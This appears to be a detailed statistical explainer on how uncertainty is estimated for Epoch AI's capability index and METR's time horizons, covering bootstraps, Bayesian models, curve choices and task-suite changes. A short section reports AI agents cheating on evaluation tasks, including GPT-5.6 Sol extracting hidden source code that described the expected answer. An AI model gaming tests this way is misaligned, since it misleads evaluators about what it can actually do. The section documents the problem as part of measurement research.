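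If Ho and colleagues dropped half the benchmarks, 0.43 to 0.64 is a reasonable 95% interval for the uncertainty from benchmark choice. If they dropped a fifth, the interval should be twice as wide, about 0.33 to 0.75, and if they dropped a tenth, it should be roughly 0.2 to 0.9. These are approximations because the trend is not a simple average. The median is less sensitive to the fraction dropped, and its closeness to 0.55 suggests that no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the trend.

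The subset test also leaves out the scatter of models around the trend line. Ho and colleagues account for this scatter in a separate 95% interval, from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, but they calculate it with the benchmarks held fixed. If the subsets contained half the benchmarks and the two sources of error were independent, the combined interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.70.

### The 500 bootstrap samples

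Epoch AI does not specify whether it redrew benchmarks, models or individual scores to produce the 500 bootstrap samples behind its September 2026 intervals. It probably redrew benchmarks or individual scores, and may also have redrawn models. The upper limit for Qwen3-Max is 14 points above its estimate, so about 5% of the samples gave an estimate at least that high. Redrawing only the other models would leave all of Qwen3-Max's own scores in place and would be unlikely to move its estimate that far.

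Suppose developers had trained their newer models on material like one of the benchmarks, which inflated every new model's score on it. A bootstrap over benchmarks would leave that benchmark out of some samples, so the interval would reflect how much the result depends on it. A bootstrap over individual scores would almost never leave out all of that benchmark's scores, so the standard error could be several times too small for a comparison between model generations, as the example with 10 benchmarks and 20 models shows.

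Epoch AI then used the same 500 samples for its trends. It refitted the line through frontier models in each sample, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes give a 90% interval for the rate of progress. To predict the score of the next frontier model, it also had to include the scatter of models around the line:

$$P(\text{next score} \le x) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} T_i\!\left(\frac{x - L_i}{s_i}\right)$$

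Here *L_i* is the height of the line in sample *i* at the date of the forecast, *s_i* is the typical distance of models from that line, and *T_i* is the cumulative distribution function of Student's *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom that depend on the number of models in the fit. Each sample produces a forecast distribution, and the formula averages the 500 distributions. The prediction interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average.

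The trend for reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) is projected to reach 170.0 at the start of 2027, with a prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The formula covers uncertainty in the scores, the slope and the scatter, but it assumes that progress stays on a straight line, so it does not account for a change of pace after the last data point.

### Why some intervals are lopsided

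A few inconsistent scores can produce an interval like the one for Qwen3-Max, which extends much further above the estimate than below it. Suppose a model has three informative scores. Two imply a capability of 142, and the third implies 158 but carries an eighth of the total weight, perhaps because it comes from a noisier or shallower benchmark. The estimate is then 144. In a benchmark bootstrap, about 9% of draws omit both benchmarks that imply 142 but keep the third, so the estimate becomes 158. About a third of draws keep at least one of the two and omit the third, so the estimate becomes 142. The 90% interval therefore runs from 142 to 158, extending 2 points below the original estimate and 14 above it.

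Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024 has the opposite problem, with an interval that extends 11 points below its estimate and 2 above. So does MiniMax-M2.5, with an estimate of 146.8 and an interval from 140.2 to 147.9. One or two high scores may be raising these models' estimates.

Scores near 100% cause another kind of lopsidedness. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, raising a score from 95% to 98% raises the implied capability by 9.5 points, while lowering it to 92% reduces the implied capability by only 5 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives symmetric margins because it approximates the curve by a straight line at each score.

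The anchors can also skew intervals. If the raw distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 10% smaller in one sample than in the central estimate, re-anchoring stretches the scale and moves a model at 170 up to 174.4. If the distance is 10% larger, the model moves down only to 166.4. This helps explain why the prediction interval for 2027 extends further upwards than downwards. The skew reverses for old, weak models such as LLaMA-7B, whose interval extends further downwards.

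Stretching has little effect close to an anchor, yet many models near Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similarly lopsided intervals. The intervals for GPT-4o (November 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) and Grok-2 all extend 4 to 5 points below the estimate but only 1 to 2 above it. This is probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw estimate is itself lopsided. When that estimate rises in a sample, re-anchoring returns it to 130 and lowers the scores of nearby models.

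### The Bayesian model since November 2026

The current method estimates uncertainty with a Bayesian model instead of resampling. The model starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. The result is a distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. Álvarez and Barry present these uncertainty estimates as better justified than the earlier ones.

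The ECI's S-shaped curve gives an expected score *μ* for each model on each benchmark. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores scatter around it according to a beta distribution, which, like the scores, stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\phi_b,\ (1-\mu)\phi_b\big), \qquad \phi_b = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

Each benchmark has its own noise level $\sigma_b$, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. At an expected score of $\mu$, the standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%.

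A noise level of 0.1 means that the scores scatter as much as they would if the benchmark had only 25 independent questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so most of that noise would have to come from something other than the sampling of questions, such as test settings or a model's particular strengths. Estimating the noise from the data is therefore better than calculating it from the number of questions.

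The priors for capabilities and difficulties are flat, with every raw value from −50 to 50 equally likely. The slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, so the model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate the typical value and how much benchmarks vary. A benchmark with only a few scores then gets a slope close to the typical one, unless its scores are strong evidence for a different one. The model uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so it does not assume that newer AI models are better.

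The software draws several thousand complete sets of parameters that are plausible given the scores, normally 1,000 from each of four runs. Epoch AI re-anchors each set, reports the average of each model's ECI values and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% credible interval. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the true value has a 90% chance of being in that interval. Epoch AI checks whether the four runs agree after every fit and, if they don't, repeats the fit with more draws.

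When benchmarks disagree about a model, the estimated noise rises, which tends to widen the model's Bayesian interval. The interval so includes part of the uncertainty from benchmark choice. Sparse links between eras should widen it too. It also avoids the abrupt jumps that occur in a bootstrap when a resample omits most of a model's informative scores.

However, the beta distribution treats every miss as independent. A benchmark may favour one new model by chance, but if it favours all new models, the misses have a common cause. Suppose ten new models are tested on the same five benchmarks, and each benchmark favours or penalises the whole generation by an amount with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. The generation's average then has a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. Treating the 50 misses as independent gives 4/√50, or 0.6 points. PISA's analysts would make the same mistake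 if they reduced the link error because they were averaging over 35 countries.

Developers could create such shared errors by optimising their models for benchmarks. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers. Open-weight models as a class might therefore score too high on the same benchmarks. A Bayesian model could allow for this with an extra term for each combination of benchmark and release period, but its intervals would be wider.

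The credible intervals are also calculated with a fixed cut-off for perfect scores, so they leave out the uncertainty about which cut-off to use. The choice of cut-off could explain Tim H's result. Suppose the noise level is 0.1. If Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%, a model with an expected score of 99% is about nine times as likely to produce that recorded score as a model with an expected score of 95%. If Epoch AI recorded it as 99%, the two models would be equally likely to produce it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, these models differ in capability by 17 ECI points. A model's scores on other benchmarks usually prevent its estimated capability from changing that much.

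### A Bayesian index with human baselines

The policy lab that rebuilt the ECI with sparser data in 2026 used the same kind of Bayesian model and added nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse. No single scale can reproduce both orderings, so whether AI is ahead of an average person depends on which kind of benchmark has more weight.

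In its single-scale version, the lab dropped eight benchmarks that are easy for humans. That makes the human scores easier to fit, but it also excludes people's best results. A bootstrap over the full set would have given the human groups wide intervals, which would fairly reflect how inconsistent the benchmarks are about human ability.

The lab then replaced the single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted left-out scores much better than one did. But because each test-taker had so few scores, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of scales. To get a stable answer, the lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and assumed that new releases in a model family would probably be better than their predecessors, especially after a long gap.

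The second assumption makes the index less suitable for measuring progress. If a recent model has few scores, the prior pulls its estimate towards the assumed improvement, so a trend through such estimates partly reflects the assumption. The ECI's priors, by contrast, do not depend on release order.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and both placements fit the scores equally well. In the six-run solution, the best models have probably passed the average human on abstract puzzles, but in the four-run solution they have not. The forecast dates for AI overtaking particular groups differ by months or years between the two solutions. An interval calculated within one solution omits this disagreement, and the lab reports the two sets of forecasts separately.

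The lab also checked how often actual scores fell near the middle of their predicted ranges. This happened more often than expected, so the ranges for individual scores were too wide. Intervals for trends could still be too narrow, because testing one score at a time would barely reveal a 3-point error shared by all new models' capability estimates.

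## How is uncertainty calculated for METR's time horizons?

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon by redrawing its tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For most models, the resulting 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to about double. For the latest models it is wider, because they can do nearly all of METR's tasks.

Within one version of the suite, METR scores all models on the same tasks, so it doesn't need overlapping benchmarks to compare old models with new ones. But a different selection of tasks would have given different horizons. Resampling the tasks measures this effect, much as resampling link items or benchmarks does for the other scales.

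### From attempts to a time horizon

Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, HCAST has 157 longer software tasks, and RE-Bench has five machine-learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. An AI agent usually attempts each task six or eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. The pass mark for RE-Bench is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

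Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, modelled the chance of success as

$$p_{a,t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_a(\log h_a - \log t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_a)^{\beta_a}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h_a* is the 50% time horizon of model *a*, and *β_a* is the slope of its curve. The human time is normally the geometric mean time of the people who completed the task. An ordinary IRT model would estimate each task's difficulty from the AI models' results, but METR uses human time. Two one-hour tasks therefore count as equally hard even if AI models fail one of them much more often.

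METR chooses *h_a* and *β_a* to maximise the weighted log-likelihood

$$\sum_t \frac{s_t \ln p_{a,t} + f_t \ln(1 - p_{a,t})}{\sqrt{n_t}}$$

where *s_t* and *f_t* are the shares of the model's attempts at task *t* that succeeded and failed, and *n_t* is the number of tasks in the same family. Families contain between 1 and 20 tasks. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as separate evidence and treating them as a single task. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, according to METR's March 2026 study of its modelling assumptions.

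The fitted curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

$$h_a(p) = h_a\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta_a}, \qquad h_a(80\%) = h_a\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta_a}$$

In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope of 0.86. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of 0.59.

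The flatter the curve, the harder it is to locate the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose a different set of tasks would have raised a model's chance of success on a task from 50% to 62%, an increase of 0.5 in the log-odds. That would multiply the horizon by e^(0.5/β), where β is the slope of the curve. This factor is 1.8 for a slope of 0.86 and 2.3 for a slope of 0.59.

### Redrawing families, tasks and attempts

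METR's hierarchical bootstrap has these steps:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, as many as the suite contains (about 80).
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the model's attempts with replacement.
4. Recalculate the family weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.
5. For the trend, fit a straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates, and convert its slope into a doubling time.
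6. Repeat all this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give a 95% interval.

The bootstrap starts with families because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. PISA calculates its errors by unit for the same reason. When a draw leaves out a family, it leaves out all of that family's tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task add little information. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, eight attempts at one task would provide about as much information about its success rate on tasks of that length as single attempts at 1.4 different tasks.

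Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all of the model's attempts had the same outcome. If the attempts had been independent and the fitted curves correct, the figure would have been about 60%. A standard error that treated every attempt as separate evidence would therefore be much too small. The bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole tasks.

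If anything, redrawing at all three levels makes the interval slightly too wide. Redrawing families alone captures the differences between the tasks and attempts inside them, so redrawing tasks and attempts as well counts some of that variation twice.

### Errors that models share

If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI models, the estimate will be too high for every model with a horizon near two hours. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the errors in models' estimates to be highly correlated, and have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. They also found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models.

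Suppose two models' log horizons have the same standard error *σ*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sigma_{\text{difference}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

If two models' horizons are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2.7 when the errors are independent and 1.7 when their correlation is 0.73. The second figure is illustrative because errors in horizons may be more or less correlated than results on tasks. Even a factor of 1.7 is too large for close comparisons. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

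A bootstrap reproduces these shared errors only if it uses the same redrawn tasks for all models in each round. METR's descriptions don't make clear whether its bootstrap does this. The paper's argument about correlated errors suggests that the draws are shared, but the March 2026 study says that METR runs the bootstrap independently for each model. This may only mean that METR fits each model's curve separately after a shared draw, which is possible because the curves have no parameters in common. Sharing draws affects the uncertainty in the trend but not the interval for a single model.

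An error that multiplied all horizons by the same factor would cancel out of the doubling time, as PISA's link error cancels out of comparisons within a round. But the horizons of GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes) depend on different tasks, so models share errors mostly with others of similar ability, which tend to be from about the same time. Several models from 2024 are therefore not independent checks on the trend.

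Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either way. Their trend covers 12 frontier models, nine of them from GPT-4 onwards. If each horizon were uncertain by a factor of 2 and the 12 errors were independent, the doubling time would be uncertain by only about 9%. If the nine newer models shared one error and the three older ones another, the figure would be about 16%. The published 19% is closer to 16% than to 9%, which suggests common draws, but larger errors for the earliest models could also explain the interval's width. Anyone who relies on the interval should therefore check METR's public analysis code.

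The three-level bootstrap also keeps the list of models fixed, so it omits the uncertainty from having only a dozen of them. Kwa and colleagues examined this uncertainty in a separate sensitivity analysis, where they also resampled the models.

### Intervals of 5 to 66 hours

The intervals for individual frontier models have become very wide. Kwa reported the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured with its first suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported the interval for Opus 4.6, which METR measured with the larger suite it introduced in January 2026. METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model.

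| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 16 h or more | 8.5–55 h | 6 |

Kwa takes these intervals literally. In the note on Opus 4.5, Kwa said that METR's code would give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes in 2.5% of random draws, and that Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

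The upper limits are further from the estimates than the lower ones because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The two horizons of Opus 4.6 determine its whole curve, which gives it a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task. So METR has hardly any data on tasks that Opus 4.6 nearly always fails. A draw with slightly fewer failures on long tasks can move the 50% point well beyond 30 hours. A draw with more failures lowers it less, because the many successes on shorter tasks limit the drop.

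Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often has to guess how long the very long ones take people. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, on the day it added Mythos Preview to its results.

Mythos Preview has the narrowest interval of the three in relative terms, but only its estimate reaches METR's limit. The bootstrap assumes that the logistic curve continues beyond the longest tasks. Resampling the existing tasks cannot test this assumption, so a narrow interval near the top of the suite's range is weak evidence of precision.

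### When a few tasks decide the result

Critics of the time horizon object that very few tasks determine a leading model's score. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but the first suite had only 14 tasks that were between one and four hours long.

If 14 tasks are evenly spaced over the two doublings from one hour to four, solving one more task raises a model's fitted horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Solving three more instead of one would raise it by about 35%, enough to look like a new generation of model. This rough calculation assumes the same spacing at other lengths, a fixed slope and no family weights.

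METR's March 2026 study gives a real example. METR has made 34 of the 228 tasks public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

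Alexander Barry, who wrote the study, thinks that Opus 4.6's scores on these tasks are legitimate and don't come from having seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising code or models. Barry therefore thinks the large change mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, a real strength in one kind of work can add hours to a model's overall horizon.

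Kwa concedes much of the objection. METR built only about 170 tasks for the first suite because it preferred quality to quantity, and Kwa says this was fine at first but became a problem once models could do most of the tasks. Kwa still defends the long-run trend, on the grounds that human times in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so a 50% error in one model's horizon has little effect on a slope fitted over six years. That argument is convincing for the slope, but it doesn't help with ranking the latest models or measuring progress over a few months. METR has since increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which makes the estimates less dependent on any one long task.

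### Curves that give different horizons

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximised the log-likelihood above minus a penalty proportional to *β_a*². This penalty, a form of regularization, made every curve a little flatter. A flatter curve that still matches a strong model's successes on shorter tasks crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised strong models' horizons. It tended to lower weak models' horizons. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Nobody could have detected the mistake from the old intervals, because all 10,000 draws included the same penalty.

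The logistic curve has a similar problem because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which AI models occasionally fail. If the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, a failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as it would if the curve gave a 50% chance. The fit therefore flattens the whole curve to give such failures a higher probability, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

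Barry demonstrated this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried 11 alternatives. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, some made the fit less sensitive to those failures, and others, such as a rolling average, used no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

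To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it. The most accurate was a logistic curve with the same slope for all models. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below METR's estimate. With a shared slope, METR would have to fit all models together, so each bootstrap sample would have to use the same redrawn tasks for every model.

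Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a common slope works better. METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and this made better predictions than the common-slope model on all 12 of their measures. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller gain than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

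The flat stretch matters most for six models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the flexible curve gives almost the same results as the common-slope version. The 12 measures are averages over all 26 models, and for most individual models the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

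### Noise in human task times

METR's model treats the human time for each task as known exactly, but people's times vary a lot. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it has no valid measurements for them. The problem is worst for the long tasks that matter most for measuring leading models. METR reports that only five of its 31 tasks of at least eight hours have measured human times.

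Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of individual completion times were within a factor of 3 of the true time, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, so with four successful attempts, 80% of the averages would be within a factor of about 1.6.

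Random errors in the task times bias the horizons. Suppose ten tasks each really take eight hours, and METR has to estimate their length. On average, one will be rated above 32 hours and another below two hours. A model that can do eight-hour tasks then seems to succeed at a task of more than 32 hours. The longest ratings in a suite are especially likely to be too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The errors also flatten the curve, so 80% horizons are too low.

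Barry used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate the effect. It adds extra noise to the human times, refits the horizon and finds how the result changes with the amount of noise. It then extends that relationship backwards to estimate what the result would have been without any noise. If *λ* is the added variance as a multiple of the variance already present, the fitted relationship is

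$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{b\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(-1) = h(0)\,e^{-b}$$

For Opus 4.6, the fit implies that doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 56%. If so, removing the noise would lower the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Across several versions of the logistic model with separate slopes, the reduction ranges from about 25% to 40%.

The extrapolation is very uncertain. In the simulations with twice the original variance, the 95% range ran from no change to a 150% increase. Barry could not rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, capping all human times at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. When the models share a common slope, the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 is only 6%, probably because noise at the end of the suite can no longer flatten that model's curve independently of the others.

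Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, even though a failure after ten hours suggests the task takes more than ten hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would also raise the average human time, by about 25%.

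ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. If this uncertainty is independent of the rest, it is a little over half as large as the uncertainty METR already reports. Some of it may be counted twice, because a bootstrap that redraws tasks also redraws the errors in their times, so METR's intervals already include part of the scatter these errors cause. They do not include the bias, which is present in every draw.

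### Why the choice of tasks still comes first

The changes to the analysis have a large effect on Opus 4.6, but its interval is even larger:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 12 h (interval 5.3–66 h) |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
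| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

This is why Barry considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. It often changes a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction, and reasonable alternative analyses generally give horizons within the resulting interval. Barry considers the second major source to be that the time a task takes humans is a very imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model.

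The ranking is reasonable, but it concerns the width of the interval, not where its centre should be. Almost all of Barry's changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so they don't average out as random errors would. When Barry combined private tasks and the noise correction with four different curves, the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, on either side of the published lower limit. However, counting failed human attempts would cancel much of the reduction from any one of these changes. The true horizon of Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks may well be below 12 hours, but the evidence does not justify replacing that figure with a specific lower one.

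The bootstrap measures only part of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because it resamples only tasks already in the suite. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR estimated time horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program through its screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours therefore applies only to tasks like those in the suite. PISA's link error has the same limitation when a new framework adds skills that earlier tests did not cover.

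### Cheating and longer tasks

How METR treats cheating has also become a source of uncertainty. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, and METR's reviewers have to find these attempts and decide how to score them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such cases. A bootstrap would not capture this uncertainty, because it resamples attempts that reviewers have already scored.

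METR has also extended its tasks beyond those behind the 16-hour warning. On November 20, 2026, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

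Longer tasks give METR the data on failures that it lacked for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But few people will spend a week or more on a test, so METR may have to estimate more of the human completion times. If those estimates are only as accurate as the earlier ones, a task rated at 40 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 10 and 160 hours.

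## How much did METR's trend move when its tasks were replaced?

In January 2026 METR replaced part of its task suite, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The average horizon hardly changed for the models with published results on both suites. The trend became steeper because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by about half, while those of newer models rose by almost a quarter.

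### From 170 tasks to 228

The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, kept 155 of the 170 tasks in Time Horizon 1.0, dropped 15 and added 73. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 45% of the new suite. Most of the tasks that METR removed or revised had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit.

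Revising a task's human time can change a model's horizon even if the model performs as before. If METR re-rates a task from two hours to four, each model that can do it appears to succeed at a longer task than before. School surveys don't have this problem, because they estimate a question's difficulty from the students' answers.

All the new tasks came from HCAST, the collection of longer software tasks. The additional long tasks made the newest estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the old suite, and for only 5 of the 31 in the new one. In a note that METR (2026) published a week before the change, Kwa passed on a colleague's concern. Tom Cunningham had pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long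 tasks, it could also misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

When METR replaced its tasks, it also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite. It left out some models because they were no longer available and others because they had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

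### Seven models on both suites

METR's comparison gives old and new horizons for seven models. The last column below shows each change in doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old one. A change of +1 means the horizon doubled, and −1 means it halved.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
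| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

The mean change is −0.06 doublings, or about 4%, so the two suites agree very well on average. The standard deviation is 0.65 doublings, a factor of about 1.6. Most of that spread comes from the difference between model generations. Estimates for the five newer models rose by 0.30 doublings on average, while those for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 0.93. The newer models therefore gained 1.2 doublings relative to GPT-4, or a factor of 2.3.

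The five increases aren't independent evidence, because models tend to succeed at the same tasks. The two decreases probably share causes too. But GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that METR left out of this comparison, shows a similar decline. In METR's tests of the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software to about 5 minutes with the new ones, or roughly 0.9 doublings.

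### Why a single link error would miss the tilt

PISA's current method could estimate a link error from these seven changes, with models in place of countries. The ordinary standard deviation of the changes is 0.65 doublings, but PISA's robust measure gives only 0.32 because it gives less weight to outliers. The outliers here are the two GPT-4 versions, which are the main reason the trend changed.

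Even the larger figure would add nothing to the uncertainty of the doubling time for the trend since 2023. METR estimates that trend from a single suite, and PISA's link error cancels out of comparisons within one round. The choice of suite nevertheless changed the doubling time by a fifth.

What matters for the trend is whether the new suite stretches the scale. A straight-line fit to the seven changes gives

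$$\log_2\frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}} \approx 0.26\,\log_2\frac{h_{\text{old}}}{58\text{ minutes}}$$

where the two *h* terms are a model's horizons on the new and old suites. A model with an old horizon of 58 minutes keeps it, stronger models gain and weaker ones lose. One doubling on the old suite becomes 1.26 doublings on the new one. The formula would give GPT-4o, which isn't part of the fit, a new horizon of 5.7 minutes, close to METR's result of about 5.

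However, the figure of 26% depends heavily on which versions of GPT-4 are included. It falls to 18% without the November 2023 version, rises to 33% without the March 2023 version, and is only 3% if both are left out. The fit also predicts a gain of 0.60 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5, which gained only 0.15. The new suite may just place models from around the time of GPT-4 lower and all later models somewhat higher, rather than stretch the scale evenly.

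### The effect on doubling times

METR published these doubling times with the new suite, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite. The 20% is roughly the reduction in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rises by 26%, which would increase the annual growth in time horizons from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. For models since 2024, doublings per year rise by 23%.

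Part of the difference could in principle come from the choice of models, since METR's old frontier had 17 models and the new one has 11. But the doubling time also falls by 21% when the same seven models from the comparison are used for both trends. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 days with the new ones. With only the five newer models, the doubling time barely changes, from 122 days to 118. So the steeper trend since 2023 depends heavily on the lower estimates for GPT-4. The decline in GPT-4o's horizon probably contributed to the steeper trend since 2024.

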